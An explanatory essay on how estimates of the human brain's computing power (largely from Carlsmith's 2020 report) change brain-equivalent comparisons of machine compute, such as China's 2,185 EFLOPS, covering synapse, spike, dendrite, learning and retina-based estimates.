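# Brain-Equivalent Compute Estimates: Sensitivity Analysis and Selection Bias

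## What a brain-equivalent compute figure says

A brain-equivalent compute figure expresses the computing capacity of a machine, a data centre or a country as a number of human brains. The writer divides the rate at which the hardware computes by an estimate of the rate at which one brain computes. Published estimates for the brain differ by many orders of magnitude, so the figure depends largely on which estimate the writer chooses.

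For example, China's capacity for AI computing, which officials call "intelligent computing", had reached 2,185 EFLOPS by the end of June 2026, according to the country's industry ministry. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) reported the figure in July, and Science and Technology Daily's *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reached 2,185 EFLOPS* repeated it in August. That is 2.185 × 10²¹ (2.185e21) arithmetic operations per second. It equals about 220 million human brains if one brain is worth 1e13 operations per second, 2.2 million at 1e15, 22,000 at 1e17, and about two at 1e21.

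All four brain figures come from Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a careful review written for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy in consultation with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith found estimates from 1e13 to 1e17 plausible, thought it more likely than not that 1e15 is enough to match the brain's abilities, and put the chance that more than 1e21 is required at under 10%. A reader could cite his work to support a brain count as high as the population of a large country or, by stretching his findings, as low as a couple.

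### The units and the formula

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, meaning an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored as significant digits and an exponent, much as in scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. News reports usually write this as FLOPS with a prefix, so a PFLOPS is 1e15 FLOP/s and an EFLOPS is 1e18. The Chinese total counts operations on 16-bit numbers, according to IT之家's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026).

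The human brain has roughly 1e11 neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical impulse that runs down a long fibre to the neuron's synapses, the junctions where it meets other neurons. A spike that arrives at a synapse can trigger a release of chemicals that makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. The brain has perhaps 1e14 to 1e15 synapses. A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it produces per second. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a shorter summary of the same work, favours an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. He calls the arrival of one spike at one synapse a "spike through synapse", and most published brain figures start from a count of these events.

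The comparison itself is a single division:

N = M / B

Here M is the machine figure in FLOP/s, B is the brain figure in FLOP/s, and N is the number of brain-equivalents, a count in a chosen unit, like horsepower. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, uses the same ratio, M/B, to ask how much machine computation a civilisation's energy supply could support. Sharma sets B at 1e16, so the Chinese total would equal about 220,000 brains. Sharma calls the result a yardstick and does not claim that this much silicon reproduces a mind.

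N is inversely proportional to B, so a brain figure ten times too low gives ten times too many brains. The machine figure also changes, but far less. 周 and 赵 reported in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (2026) that the Chinese total had risen to 2,592 EFLOPS by the end of September, up 146% on a year before. Even at that rate, China would need about ten years to raise its brain count by a factor of 10,000, the same increase a writer gets by using a brain figure of 1e13 instead of 1e17.

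### Four things "equivalent" can mean

Estimates of B vary partly because neurons are poorly understood and partly because people who speak of "the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain" are asking different questions, often without noticing.

Carlsmith illustrates this with a bridge. Suppose the only bridge across the local river is steel, and somebody asks how many bricks are equivalent to it. Bricks can make a good bridge, but the question has no answer until the asker explains what "equivalent" means. It could mean enough bricks to carry the same traffic, enough to copy the steel structure girder by girder, or enough for the masons who live nearby to build a bridge with, and each reading gives its own number. Carlsmith began his project expecting to find an agreed meaning for brain FLOP/s and came to doubt that there was one. He sorts the candidate meanings into four groups.

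On one reading, a brain-equivalent compute figure is the minimum FLOP/s needed to perform the brain's tasks by any method. A task here is a relation between inputs and outputs, such as reading a description of a hard software problem and producing working code within the hour. This definition excludes consciousness and moral status to the extent that they consist in something other than inputs and outputs. This is the broadest reading and the one closest to Carlsmith's own investigation. Its weakness is that the minimum depends on how efficient the best possible algorithm would be, and brains and existing AI systems give only indirect evidence about that.

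A stricter reading also requires the machine to do the tasks in a brain-like way, but it is hard to say how brain-like. A program might divide its work between two hemispheres, as the brain does, yet use methods within each hemisphere that no brain has ever used, and it is unclear whether that would count as simulating the brain. The same problem arises even for devices that engineers understand completely. Carlsmith's example is the MOS 6502, a simple microprocessor, running the video game Donkey Kong. He asks whether a second machine that plays the game "the way the 6502 does it" must reproduce every transistor, only the logic gates, or only the overall architecture. Each level requires a different number of FLOP/s, and he had yet to hear a criterion for choosing one.

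The question may instead concern systems that somebody could actually find, since a very efficient program might exist and never be found. B is then the FLOP/s that a system needs for a specified process to produce it. That process could be training of the kind now used in machine learning, a given amount of human engineering, or a search like evolution. Carlsmith prefers to define B as the FLOP/s that the first human-built systems to match the brain's performance will use, because that bears most directly on when such systems will arrive. But the estimator must then predict which kinds of research and training will succeed.

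The remaining group rates the brain's computing capacity as if it were a computer. Counting the brain's operations per second requires choosing what counts as an operation. The brain opens and closes many more ion channels (pores in the cell membrane) each second than it passes spikes through synapses, and "operation" could mean either. Carlsmith finds it more promising to ask for the fewest FLOP/s that would cover any useful task an arbitrarily skilled programmer could program the brain to perform. For a V100, a graphics processor that performs up to 1e14 FLOP/s, this test correctly gives 1e14. Applying it to a brain requires a distinction between programming the brain and rebuilding it, and nobody has drawn one.

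The choice of meaning matters even where the numbers agree. Carlsmith says 1e15 FLOP/s is probably enough to do the brain's tasks, by whatever method. He also gives about 1e15 as his median for running a model that has a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly its biological role. So "2.2 million brains" could mean that China's hardware could do the cognitive work of 2.2 million people, given suitable software, or that it could run 2.2 million neuron-by-neuron models. If neuroscientists discovered that each neuron needs a much richer model than Carlsmith assumed, the hardware could run fewer of these models, but it might still be able to do the work of 2.2 million people, since a program that does the brain's tasks need not contain neurons.

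### Enough and required

Suppose an engineer counts 100,000 bricks in the old bridge. The engineer now knows that 100,000 bricks are enough to bridge this river, but not whether a better design would need half as many. Similarly, the brain is one working example, and there is no proof that it uses the least compute possible.

It is much easier to argue that F FLOP/s is enough than that F FLOP/s is required. To show that it is enough, you only have to describe one method that would do the job with that much compute, while showing that it is required means ruling out every method that uses less, including those nobody has thought of. Carlsmith notes that this asymmetry applies throughout his investigation, and he words his main conclusion as a claim about what is enough.

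A brain-equivalent count is a minimum if the compute figure behind it is sufficient for one brain's tasks, and a maximum if that figure is necessary. If 1e15 FLOP/s is enough, the true requirement is 1e15 or lower, and China's hardware could match at least 2.2 million brains on those tasks. The claim that China has only 22,000 brains' worth of computing holds only if each brain requires at least 1e17. Carlsmith saw little strong positive evidence that matching the brain takes more than 1e17, even for fairly brain-like models, and he was more persuaded by arguments that less than his central range is enough than by arguments that more is necessary.

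Paul Christiano, a technical adviser on the project, expected that the brain performs at least some tasks nearly optimally while using most of its resources. If so, the amount of compute that is enough to match the brain on those tasks would be almost the same as the amount required. Carlsmith reports this idea but did not investigate it.

Arguing that a budget is enough is easier, but still uncertain. When Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a machine that proved it, so the argument rested on judgments about which biological details a model can leave out. Research on small animals gave those judgments little support. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, yet in 2020 no simulated worm behaved like the real one across a wide range of conditions. Some experts start from simple neuron models that have had some success and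 ask for evidence that more detail is necessary, while others start from the full biophysical complexity and ask for evidence that any of it can be left out. With so little data, asking for proof will rarely change either group's view, and the two starting points lead to very different estimates of brain-equivalent compute.

### What FLOP/s leaves out

A computer's power depends on more than how fast it does arithmetic. It must also store the numbers it works on and move them to the right place in time, or its arithmetic units sit idle. Carlsmith makes the idealised assumption that memory and bandwidth (the speed at which data can travel) are adequate to keep all the FLOP/s in use, but adds that in practice FLOP/s are often not the bottleneck in AI or brain modelling. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he lacked the roughly 10,000 terabytes needed to store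 the strength of every synapse, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at each time step.

Leaving out memory can change a comparison by a factor of thousands. If a brain is estimated at 1e14 FLOP/s, one V100 equals one brain in compute. But the V100 in Carlsmith's comparison has about 3e10 bytes of memory. If each synapse stores around one byte, holding a brain's 1e14 to 1e15 synapses would take some 3,000 to 30,000 of these processors. The two counts are compatible because the first measures compute and the second measures memory, which a figure in FLOP/s leaves out.

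A brain-equivalent compute figure also leaves out software, which is the larger gap for anyone forecasting AI. Carlsmith qualifies his conclusion with "given the right software" and warns that such software may be very hard to create. In machine learning, creating it also takes computation. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, needs about 1e10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 1e19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. Hardware that could run a system with the brain's abilities might therefore be far from sufficient to create one.

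### Who uses these figures

Forecasters of AI progress were among the first to use brain-equivalent compute figures. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil projected hardware growth to estimate when computers would reach such a figure. Both recognised that software was a separate problem and gave further arguments about it. Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague, used brain figures as one input to an estimate of when training various kinds of AI system would become feasible.

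A newer use is to estimate how many digital minds might exist. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026), written for the research group Rethink Priorities, defines digital minds as AI systems with traits such as stable goals, personality and flexible intelligence that make them natural candidates for moral consideration. One of Shiller's two methods projects the total capacity of AI chips, assumes a share of it for digital minds, and converts that share into individuals using an assumption about how much computation one mind takes. That assumption plays the same role as B. His other method starts from consumer demand, and he concludes that computing capacity is unlikely to be the main limit on the number of digital minds.

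Whether a supercomputer exceeds the human brain can depend on which estimate of the brain's compute is used. China's LineShine, which ranked first in the TOP500 in June 2026, runs at 2.198 EFLOPS, as James reported in *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* (2026). At 1e15 FLOP/s per brain, it equals about 2,200 brains. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025), which proposes a brain-inspired computer design, estimates the human brain at between 86 PFLOPS and 1.72 EFLOPS by one method and at 6.24 EFLOPS by another. LineShine equals about 26 brains at the lowest of those values and about a third of a brain at the highest.

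Brain compute figures are also often used to estimate the brain's energy efficiency. Sharma divides a brain figure of 1e15 to 1e17 FLOP/s by the brain's power consumption of about 20 watts and gets 5e13 to 5e15 operations per joule. Current AI hardware performs 1e12 operations per joule in sustained use, so by this estimate the brain is 50 to 5,000 times as efficient. This conclusion depends on the brain figure as much as any headcount does. At 1e13 FLOP/s, the low end of Carlsmith's plausible range, the brain performs 5e11 operations per joule, and the AI hardware is twice as efficient.

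## Estimating brain compute from synapses and spikes

Carlsmith's plausible range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s comes from a mechanistic estimate, which counts biological events in the brain and assigns each a number of FLOPs. It ignores most of what happens inside a neuron, on the grounds that events inside a cell can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets those signals right can leave out or summarise the rest.

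His formula has three parts:

Total FLOP/s = standard neuron signalling + learning + other signalling

Standard neuron signalling covers the effect of a spike when it reaches a synapse, and the process that makes a neuron fire or stay silent. He starts with the synapses:

FLOP/s at synapses = number of synapses × spikes per second × FLOPs per spike through synapse

With 1e14 synapses, 0.1 spikes per second and 1 FLOP per spike, the estimate is 1e13 FLOP/s. With 1e15 synapses, 1 spike per second and 100 FLOPs per spike, it is 1e17 FLOP/s. The number of FLOPs per spike widens this range the most and has the least evidence behind it.

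### How many spikes arrive

The number of neurons is fairly well established. In 2009 Azevedo and colleagues found 86 billion in the adult male brain, give or take 8 billion, which Carlsmith rounds to 1e11. Synapses are harder to count because they are 200 to 500 nanometres across, so only an electron microscope can show them, and they begin to decay soon after death. Most estimates range from 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron, or 1e14 to 1e15 in total. The research group AI Impacts suggests 1.8e14 to 3.2e14, towards the low end.

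Of the inputs to these estimates, firing rates differ most from what early estimators assumed. Ralph Merkle and Carver Mead assumed that each synapse receives about 10 spikes per second, and Nick Bostrom assumed 100. Recordings from living brains usually show rates between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second, although some neurons can fire more than 100 times per second. Even the recorded rates may be too high, because electrodes tend to pick up active cells and miss quiet ones.

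The brain's energy supply gives an independent check on spike rates. After a spike, a neuron uses energy to pump ions back across its membrane. In 2003 Lennie used the energy needed per spike to estimate that neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, average 0.16 spikes per second. When he chose values that all tended to understate that energy, the average rose only to 0.94. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body does.

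That is very hard to reconcile with an average of 100 spikes per second and somewhat hard to reconcile with 10. Carlsmith gives the energy evidence the most weight and uses 0.1 to 1, although the experts he consulted tended to use 1 to 10. If the true average were 10, the top of his compute range would rise to 1e18. Lennie's calculation also covers only the cortex, while Carlsmith applies the rate to the whole brain.

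Multiplying synapses by firing rate gives 1e13 to 1e15 spikes through synapses per second.

### What one spike costs

The simplest estimate is one FLOP for each spike that arrives at a synapse. The spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by some amount, called the synaptic weight, and a computer can model that with one addition. Artificial neural networks also need a multiplication because their units send graded values, which have to be multiplied by the weight, whereas a biological spike either arrives or does not.

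The addition need not be very precise. In 2015, Bartol and colleagues estimated that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits of information, enough for about 26 distinguishable strengths. Other estimates range from 0.25 to 5 bits, and one for the neuron's voltage is 6 to 7 bits. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough. His FLOP is therefore less precise than the 16-bit FLOP in China's total, but dividing that total by his brain estimate to get a number of brains treats the two as equal.

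When a spike arrives, a real synapse releases each packet of neurotransmitter, the chemical that carries the signal across the gap, with only a certain probability. Simulating this by drawing a random number from a simple distribution takes little compute, and most network models leave the noise out altogether. Erik De Schutter, one of the neuroscientists Carlsmith interviewed, thought it an open question whether the brain manipulates the noise in more complicated ways.

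Modelling the timing of a synapse's response could take more compute. The channels that a spike opens in the receiving neuron take time to close, so the spike's effect follows a curve over time. In a 2010 estimate, Sarpeshkar treats this curve as central to what a synapse computes. He allows 40 FLOPs per spike for a filter whose response lasts 20 milliseconds. Two other experts thought that a model could summarise the curve with little compute or leave it out.

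Carlsmith sets his upper figure at 100 FLOPs per spike, which covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves a margin for anything else he might be missing. He estimated the 100 rather than taking it from a measurement, starting from one FLOP and noting that a 10- to 100-fold cushion would cover the complications he knew of. He admits that his "low" and "high" values are not principled choices.

### Counting events or time steps

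The estimate so far counts no computation for a synapse between spikes. This structural choice about what to count affects the result more than the value of any single input above. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, 1e14 to 1e15 synapses need 1e17 to 1e18 updates per second, which the estimator must then multiply by the FLOPs per update.

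A synapse that receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second gets 1,000 to 10,000 times as many updates as spikes. The biology is the same in both cases, but the brain count for China's 2,185 EFLOPS falls by the same factor:

| What the estimator counts | Brain figure (FLOP/s) | Brains in 2,185 EFLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 FLOP per spike through synapse | 1e13 to 1e15 | 2.2 million to 220 million |
| 100 FLOPs per spike through synapse | 1e15 to 1e17 | 22,000 to 2.2 million |
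| 1 FLOP per synapse per millisecond | 1e17 to 1e18 | 2,200 to 22,000 |

If nothing relevant changes at a synapse between spikes, the extra updates amount to adding zero. Much current AI hardware wastes work on them, but Carlsmith sees that as an engineering problem, which some newer chips aim to avoid. In a 2009 simulation, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues avoided these extra updates by updating synapses only when a spike arrived, while still updating neurons at every step.

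Time steps make more sense if something at the synapse keeps changing between spikes, such as a fading current or the level of a chemical involved in learning. Even then, a program can often work out a simple decay in one calculation when the next spike arrives, however long the gap. But it cannot do so if many variables keep affecting one another between spikes.

The case for counting events is stronger when the question is how much compute is enough, because one workable method that uses little compute is sufficient to answer it. Counting time steps is a better guide to what a conventional simulator would use. Sandberg and Bostrom, who estimated the compute needed to emulate a brain at different levels of detail, counted time steps by default, as did the neuroscientist Henry Markram. Time-step counting is the first thing to check for in a brain figure of 1e18 or more.

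### Deciding when to fire

A model must also decide when each neuron fires. With at least a thousand times as many synapses as neurons, this might seem too cheap to matter. But a model neuron usually has to check whether to fire at every time step, and that makes up for the smaller number of neurons. Carlsmith scales three models up to 1e11 neurons:

| Neuron model | FLOPs per step | Length of step | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for the brain |
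|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 10 ms | 100 | 1e13 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1 ms | about 10,000 | about 1e15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 120 | 0.1 ms | about 1,000,000 | about 1e17 |

A ReLU, a standard unit in artificial neural networks, passes on positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic of neuroscience, uses differential equations to track the ion currents through a neuron's membrane. Eugene Izhikevich's model replaces these with two short equations, and he says it reproduces the same firing patterns. The compute figures for both biological models come from his 2004 comparison, which Carlsmith did not check.

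The table gives 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, the same range as for synapses. Carlsmith thinks a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron would be more than enough, and his impression is that many computational neuroscientists who have a view would agree.

Part of his evidence is that simpler models predict spikes fairly well. Brette and Gerstner, for example, used a simplified model to predict 96% of the spikes of a more detailed one, to within 2 milliseconds. This is weaker evidence if the detailed model is itself wrong. Naud and Gerstner reported in a 2012 review that simple models captured 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes in real pyramidal cells, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. In those experiments, however, researchers injected current directly into the body of a cell in a dish, bypassing the dendrites, the branches where most signals arrive.

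A circuit of about 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and their relatives maintains a muscle rhythm, and Hodgkin-Huxley models of the whole circuit reproduce this rhythm well. Very different neuron and synapse settings produce nearly the same rhythm, so a model need not copy every biological value exactly. But Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, pointed out that most models fail to capture its smooth transitions between rhythms.

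The checks at every time step might also be unnecessary. Paul Christiano suggested that a model could collect a neuron's inputs over a longer period and then work out all its spikes at once. Sarpeshkar appears to count compute for a firing decision only when the neuron fires. Either method would lower the totals in the table.

### What the dendrites add

All three models treat dendrites as wires that carry signals to the cell body. But in real dendrites, signals that arrive close together can have a combined effect different from their sum, and dendrites can produce spikes of their own. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as the cell bodies. Carlsmith considers dendritic computation the largest uncertainty in how much compute firing decisions require.

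Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued that the branching shape of dendrites limits how much compute their nonlinear processing adds. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, adding them up takes 1,000 FLOPs, and putting the sum through a nonlinear function (one whose output is not simply proportional to its input) takes perhaps 10 more, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs are instead divided among 10 branches, each with its own nonlinear function, and the results are combined at the cell body, the total rises only to 1,120. A dendritic tree cannot have more such branches than inputs, so on these assumptions the compute can grow at most about elevenfold.

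The argument is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the model already uses a FLOP for every input at every time step. If the model counts operations only when spikes arrive, a neuron with 1,000 synapses that each receive one spike per second handles about one spike per millisecond. If the neuron also has to recalculate 100 or 1,000 branches each millisecond, the compute it needs grows by the same factor.

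David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem tested how hard it is to imitate a neuron, including its dendrites. As Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron* (2021) describes, they trained an artificial network to mimic a simulated neuron. The simulation was a detailed biophysical model of a large pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the rodent cortex. They gave the simulated cell random synaptic inputs and trained the network to predict the cell's voltage and spikes millisecond by millisecond.

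The network needed seven layers of 128 channels each. At that size, it explained 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage and predicted spikes with an AUC of 0.9911. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to a randomly chosen one without. Perfect prediction gives an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

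Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, proteins at synapses that amplify the current sharply when enough signals arrive together. When the researchers removed the receptors' effects from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

Carlsmith calculated the seven-layer network's compute from its design. The first layer combines 1,278 synaptic inputs over 35 time steps for 128 channels, which takes 5.7 million multiply-and-add operations per millisecond. The other six layers take 3.4 million. The total is about 1e10 operations per second, or 2e10 FLOP/s if multiplications and additions count separately. For 1e11 neurons, that comes to 1e21 to 2e21 FLOP/s, so China's entire computing capacity would equal one or two brains.

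The 1e21 is the cost of one way of imitating one simulated cell, multiplied by the number of neurons in the brain. It would be a requirement only if nothing cheaper could do the neuron's job, and there are several reasons to doubt that:

- Beniaguev and colleagues themselves describe the network as an upper bound and expect that a smaller one may do as well. Their network was already a large saving. Carlsmith very loosely puts the biophysical simulation it imitates at 1e10 FLOPs per millisecond, about a thousand times as much.
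- The network had to match individual spikes and the voltage very closely. In many parts of the brain, the average firing rate may be all that matters.
- The scaling treats every neuron as a large cortical pyramidal cell. About 50 billion of the brain's neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, and these have comparatively few synapses.

The figure could also be too low, since a living cell may do things that the simulated one does not, and the network does no learning. Carlsmith treats the experiment as suggestive evidence for high estimates of brain compute, but not as strong evidence on its own.

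### The 2026 comparison of human and rat neurons

Members of the same group have since compared human and rat neurons in a study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026, which Dolan (2026) describes in *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power*. The researchers built digital models of 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal neurons and ran 12,000 ten-second simulations of each with random inputs. They trained a network with three layers of 128 units to predict each cell's spikes to the millisecond. Because the network's depth and width were the same for every cell, worse predictions indicated a more complex cell.

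They turned the AUC into a functional complexity index:

FCI = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / log₁₀(1000 × (1 − 0.9))

An AUC of 0.999 gives an index of 0, and an AUC of 0.9 gives 1. *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, a preprint of the study by Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, reports an average index of 0.38 for the human cells and 0.22 for the rat cells. These correspond to AUCs of about 0.994 and 0.997, so the gap from a perfect AUC of 1 was about twice as large for the human cells. *FCI neuron TCNs* on Hugging Face contains the trained networks from the published version, three for each neuron, and the same formula for the index.

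Dendritic area was the best single predictor of the index and accounted for 74% of its variation. Human dendrites are much larger than those of rodents. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, a review, gives an average total dendritic length of 11.6 millimetres for human pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3, against 5.5 for rodents. Synapses also contributed to the gap between the species, which shrank but did not disappear when Aizenbud and colleagues gave rat synapses to all 24 cells. They also report that 23 measurements of a cell's shape explain the index completely, but this means little because 23 measurements can fit almost any 24 scores exactly.

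The index measures how badly a network of fixed size imitates a cell, not how large a network would have to be to imitate it well, so it can't be converted into a new estimate of brain compute. It does suggest that 1e10 FLOP/s per neuron, which came from a rodent cell, could be too low for a human cell imitated equally closely. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a 2025 review, supports this by comparing one human cell with one rat cell. The human cell was harder to imitate at every network depth. Neither result shows how many more FLOPs a network would need to imitate a human cell as closely as a rodent one. Dolan adds that the study used only simulated cells, which lacked some of a living cell's ion channels, and that a network of another depth could give different index values.

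In a press release about the experiment, *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power*, Steigman (2026) claims more than the experiment showed. Steigman describes human neurons as more complex than those of other mammals, though the only other mammal in the study was the rat. Steigman also says a single human neuron has abilities equivalent to those of a deep neural network, which does not follow from the neuron being hard to imitate. As Carlsmith points out about the earlier experiment, predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but a hurricane cannot do everything a supercomputer can.

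Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a more direct test: teaching a real neuron a task such as recognising handwritten digits. Christiano was very sceptical that one neuron could do it. *What can a neuron compute* (2026), a preprint, presents single pyramidal neurons as powerful general-purpose computing units, whose performance dropped markedly without the nonlinear effects in their dendrites. It also offers predictions for experiments in living brains. If real neurons pass such tests, that will be much stronger evidence for a high estimate of brain compute than the difficulty of imitating a neuron.

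### Learning and the other signals

Synapses and neurons change with experience, and the compute budget has to cover this because brains can learn new tasks. Carlsmith allows from less than 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike through a synapse for this.

The slowest changes to synapses should take little compute. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses sit, disappeared and formed over two weeks. For faster changes, he looks at how much compute existing learning rules use. Hebbian rules, which strengthen or weaken a synapse according to activity on both sides of it, take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. Gradient descent, the usual method for training artificial networks, roughly doubles the compute needed to run the network. A more elaborate model by Benna and Fusi, in which each synapse has several variables that change at different speeds, might multiply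 the compute by 2 to 30.

Energy use is weak evidence for the same conclusion. Lennie estimates that standard signalling uses more than half of the neocortex's energy. If computation scales with energy use, learning should not need more computation than signalling.

None of these reasons is firm. Neuroscientists do not agree on how the brain learns, and it may use a rule that nobody has thought of. Konrad Kording, another expert consulted for the estimate, suggested that the brain might adjust its ion channels as well as its synapses, which are far fewer. If the chemistry of learning needs an update every millisecond, the compute required starts at 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s, for the same reason as before.

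Brain cells also communicate in ways that bypass ordinary synapses. Carlsmith accepts that some of these matter to brain function, but he doubts that they add much to the total compute.

Neuropeptides are signalling molecules that drift between cells and act on whole groups. They work slowly, and a neuron may fire several hundred times before it releases one packet. Glia, the brain's other cells, are about as numerous as neurons. If each glial cell took as much compute to model as a neuron, the total would roughly double, which is a small change when estimates span four orders of magnitude. By one estimate, a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron. Neurons' electric fields shift a neighbour's voltage by less than 0.5 millivolts, while a resting neuron needs a shift of about 15 millivolts to fire.

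Electrical synapses, which pass current directly between cells, are harder to dismiss. They act in a fraction of a millisecond, and one expert suggested modelling them with an update at every time step. They would then need less compute than chemical synapses only if they were about a thousand times rarer. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists seem to treat their role as minor. He gives the same reason for leaving out the other signals, and concedes that this view could reflect old assumptions or the limits of laboratory tools.

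Five years later, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) write in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that the importance of electrical synapses, glia and neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust the activity of many cells at once) is still poorly understood. They report that models of *C. elegans* now reproduce specific behaviours and that whole-brain models of the fruit fly reproduce known circuit activity. They hope that detailed work on these small animals will show which biological features a model can leave out.

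Synapses, firing decisions and learning each have a high estimate of 1e17 FLOP/s, which sum to 3e17. Carlsmith keeps the overall range at 1e13 to 1e17 because the estimates are too rough for a factor of three to be meaningful.

### Testing the method on a computer chip

One way to test a mechanistic estimate is to apply it to a machine whose capacity is already known. Suppose scientists found a V100 graphics processor and did not know how it worked. They might count its transistors, the tiny switches that make up its circuits, and allow one FLOP for each at every tick of the chip's clock:

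2e10 transistors × 1e9 ticks per second = 2e19 FLOP/s

The V100 performs about 1e14 FLOP/s, so the estimate is too high by a factor of 200,000. The scientists would have counted transistor events correctly, but a chip uses a great many of them to carry out one arithmetic operation.

Actual simulations have the same problem. A simulation of every transistor in the 6502 microprocessor ran at about 1,000 clock cycles per second on a computer that ran at about a billion. The original chip ran at about a million, so the simulation reached only a thousandth of the chip's speed on a much faster machine.

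Spikes and synapses could be the brain's equivalent of transistors, in which case 1e13 to 1e17 would be far too high. But the test gives no correction factor for the brain, because nobody knows how many spikes go into one useful operation. The method can also underestimate the compute needed. If the chosen parts leave out something the brain needs, a model of them will take little compute but will not work.

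### Why the range may be too low or too high

Time steps, dendrites and learning are the main reasons the brain estimate could be higher, but Carlsmith lists others. Some neurons in an owl's hearing system respond to timing differences of less than 10 microseconds, which is less than a hundredth of a one-millisecond step. If much of the brain needed that precision, a model that runs in time steps would need far more compute. The brain may also use physical and chemical processes that living tissue carries out easily but that a digital computer would need a great deal of compute to simulate.

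Even the basic counts may be wrong. Scientists long believed that the brain has ten glial cells for every neuron, until better counts showed that the ratio is about one to one. The brain could similarly turn out to have more than 1e15 synapses.

The estimate could be too low for many reasons, but they are not independent, so we can't assume that at least one of them is right. Simple models probably either work for both synapses and dendrites or fail for both because their computations are too complicated to simplify.

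Some evidence also suggests the range is too high. A few people are born without a cerebellum, which holds about 80% of the brain's neurons, and some of them reportedly have only mild intellectual impairments. Carlsmith does not respond by cutting his estimate by 80%. The cerebellum has only about a tenth of the brain's mass, uses less than a tenth of its energy and may have a similarly small share of its synapses. The estimate also has to cover everything a brain can do, and tasks such as surgery or calligraphy may depend on the cerebellum.

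Carlsmith takes more seriously the possibility that individual neurons are too fine a unit. Many neurons seem to carry the same information, perhaps because each one is unreliable and the brain needs to average over a group. Wärnberg and Kumar suggest that about 10 variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. A digital computer does not need to average out noise this way, so a program might track those variables instead of simulating each neuron. Carlsmith thinks this could make the estimate of brain compute much smaller, and he would have investigated it first if he had had more time.

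## Estimates from brain regions, energy limits and communication

Mechanistic estimates depend on which biological details a model can leave out, and neuroscientists disagree about that. Three other kinds of estimate depend less on the answer. Functional estimates start from a machine that already does the job of one part of the brain, limit estimates start from the brain's energy supply, and communication estimates start from its signal traffic.

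### Scaling up from the retina

A functional estimate takes the compute a machine needs for some task and divides it by the share of the brain that does the same task:

B = machine's FLOP/s on the task ÷ share of the brain that does the task

If a program uses 1e10 FLOP/s to do what 0.1% of the brain does, B is 1e13.

The roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its output leaves through about a million ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. As Moravec (1998) explains in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, each cell reports on edges or movement in its own patch of the image, about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each such detection:

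1e6 cells × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 1e9 instructions per second

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so Moravec estimated the whole brain at 1e14 instructions per second. If one instruction counts as one FLOP, China's 2,185 EFLOPS equals 22 million brains.

The factor of 100,000 depends on what the estimator measures. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that he first scaled up by the number of neurons and got 1e13. Carlsmith compares several options:

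| Scaled by | Brain relative to retina | Brain figure from Moravec's 1e9 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 | 1e12 to 1e13 |
| Energy use | 4,000 | 4e12 |
| Mass or volume | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4e12 to 1e14 |
| Synapses | 100,000 to 1 million | 1e14 to 1e15 |

The range for mass is wide because Moravec gives the retina's weight as 0.02 grams and Sarpeshkar gives 0.4 grams. Moravec preferred mass and volume to neuron count because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg objected that the retina and the brain differ too much in structure to compare by volume, and preferred to count neurons. Nobody has shown which measure scales with computation, and the choice can change the estimate a thousandfold.

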